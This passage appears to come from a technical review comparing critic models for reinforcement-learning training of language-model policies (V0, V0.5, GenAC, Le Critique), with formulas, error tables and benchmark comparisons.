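V0 doesn't need retraining when the policy changes, but its record of the policy's results has to be kept up to date. Suppose a policy's success rate on geometry questions has risen from 30 to 90 percent, and half of the geometry results in the record come from before the change. The success rate in the record is then 60 percent, which is wrong for both the old policy and the new one.

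Keeping only the latest results makes the record more current but shorter. With 32 past results, V0's AUC on new questions was 0.538, and it rose to 0.705 with 256 and 0.733 with 512. Its checkpoint accuracy was already 0.765 with 32 results. A short record is enough to show roughly how strong a policy is, but V0 needs a longer one to predict which questions the policy will solve.

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *V0.5*, check V0's predictions against a few new attempts by the current policy. V0.5 keeps the latest 512 results and samples 256 of them for the record. Its baseline is a weighted average of V0's prediction and the success rate in k new attempts. If these two rates differ by g, the weight on the new attempts is

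w = max(0, 1 − 1/(4kg²)).

If V0 predicts 0.9 and two of four attempts succeed, g is 0.4, w is 0.61 and the baseline is 0.66. The system then usually samples more attempts, up to about 16. If three of four succeed, g is only 0.15, so V0.5 treats the difference as chance and keeps the baseline at 0.9.

This gives a warning that an ordinary critic lacks, but four attempts can detect only large errors. If V0 predicts 0.9 and the true success rate is 0.7, V0.5 will leave the prediction unchanged about 65 percent of the time. A 4-billion-parameter policy still learned more with V0.5 and four or eight attempts per question than with GRPO and 16. With one or two attempts, training failed to converge.

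Both versions score only the question, before the policy has written anything, so they can't identify which step of a solution helped. Zhang, Sun and colleagues leave that to future work.

### GenAC: a description in the prompt

In GenAC, the method from *Bringing Value Models Back*, the critic is a language model that reads a problem and a partial solution, reasons in writing, and rates the chance of success as a whole number from 0 to 10. Its prompt also describes the policy, which the paper calls in-context conditioning. In the published example, the prompt gives the policy's size (8 billion parameters) and its average success rate on the dataset (0.29), and instructs the critic to infer the policy's abilities from the partial solution. The success rate is a running average that changes as the policy trains.

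The critic first learns to imitate reasoning written by GPT-5. It then trains by reinforcement learning on the policy's results. If it predicts v and the result is r, its reward is 1 − (r − v)², which is highest on average when v is the true chance of success.

The table shows the mean squared error of several critics with and without the policy information. All of them evaluated partial solutions from the same policy, Qwen3-8B-Base, before it had any reinforcement learning.

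| Critic | Without policy information | With policy information |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.164 | 0.129 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, untrained | 0.308 | 0.299 |
| After imitating GPT-5 | 0.164 | 0.137 |
| After training on results | 0.058 | 0.051 |

Telling GPT-5 the policy's model size and average success rate reduced its error by about a fifth, but training mattered much more. The trained critic, with only 8 billion parameters, did better without this information than GPT-5 did with it. The information leaves out most of what determines whether this particular policy will finish a solution, and the critic learned some of what is missing from the policy's results.

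This experiment couldn't show the main benefit of describing the policy, because it used only one policy. The policy's size and success rate were essentially the same in every example, so the critic could store them in its weights. The remaining gain may have come from the instruction to look for signs of ability in the partial solution. To measure the value of the description, researchers would need to train a critic on several policies and test it on others.

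In full training runs starting from Qwen3-8B-Base, GenAC averaged 51.9 percent on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 50.4 percent for PPO with a pretrained ordinary critic and 50.2 percent for GRPO. GenAC had only one run, while PPO and GRPO averaged 50.9 and 50.0 percent over three runs each. GenAC also used about 2.1 times as much computation per training step as PPO. These results don't isolate the effect of the description, because GenAC's critic also reasons before it answers, unlike the ordinary critic, and the paper reports no full run without the description.

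The paper also tested how well the critics transferred to new questions. On questions like those in training, GenAC's critic had 20 percent less error than an ordinary critic. The advantage grew to 39 percent on MATH500, 52 percent on the 2024 AIME and 49 percent on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The paper suggests this is why the critic stays useful as the policy moves away from its starting point. But the test changed only the questions, not the policy, so the claim about policy change is an inference.

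The training runs don't settle this either, because the critic kept learning from the current policy's results. A more direct test would be to freeze the critic, update only the success rate in its prompt, and compare its predictions with the true values for later checkpoints.

### Different policies with the same description

Suppose two 8-billion-parameter policies each solve half of a mixed set of problems. One solves 90 percent of the algebra problems and 10 percent of the geometry problems, and the other does the reverse. GenAC's prompt would describe them identically. Before either has written anything, the best single prediction of success on a geometry problem is 0.5, which is off by 0.4 for both.

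V0 could distinguish these two policies if its record contained enough problems of each kind. But the record contains only questions and results, so V0 could miss a difference in how policies reach their answers. Two policies might solve the same problems even though one finds and repairs its mistakes while the other rarely makes any. After a mistake, the first would be much more likely to succeed. A partial solution that already contained a repair might reveal the difference, but a critic would still have to learn what the repair implies about the policy's chance of success.

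*Le Critique* (Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison, 2026) gives the critic more specific evidence about the current policy. When the critic scores an attempt at a question, it also reads the policy's other attempts at that question and their rewards. Using this information in a baseline doesn't bias the policy's updates, because the other attempts are independent of the one the critic is scoring. The critic can also learn from what the policy wrote in those attempts, whereas GRPO's average uses only their rewards.

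They tested this on CodeIO, where a model has to predict a program's output from its input, or a possible input from its output. The critic read three other attempts by a 4-billion-parameter policy. Over three runs, the policy earned the highest rewards with this critic, followed by the group average and then, slightly behind, an ordinary critic. The evidence about the policy is as recent as the batch, but collecting it requires several attempts at every question, and V0 was meant to reduce that number.

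The critic in *Le Critique* also continued to train alongside the policy, so the experiment doesn't show whether the extra attempts could replace retraining. Venkatraman and colleagues suggest pretraining critics on data from many policies so that they adapt better when the policy changes. In their experiments, the critic had only 20 steps of pretraining, all on data from the starting policy.
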